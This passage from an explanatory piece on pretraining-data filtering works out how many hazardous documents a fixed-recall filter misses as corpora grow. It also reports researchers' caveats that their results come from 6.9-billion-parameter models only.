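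Larger models also usually train on larger corpora, so a filter with the same recall misses more documents. If the corpus of 410 million documents grew tenfold, a filter with 98.2% recall would leave 369,000 hazardous documents instead of 37,000. Keeping the number at 37,000 would require a recall of 99.82%. Many of the extra documents might repeat facts found in the first 37,000, but some would contain new ones.

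Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous skills from the few samples that filters miss, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues' models all had 6.9 billion parameters, so they can't show a trend across model sizes.
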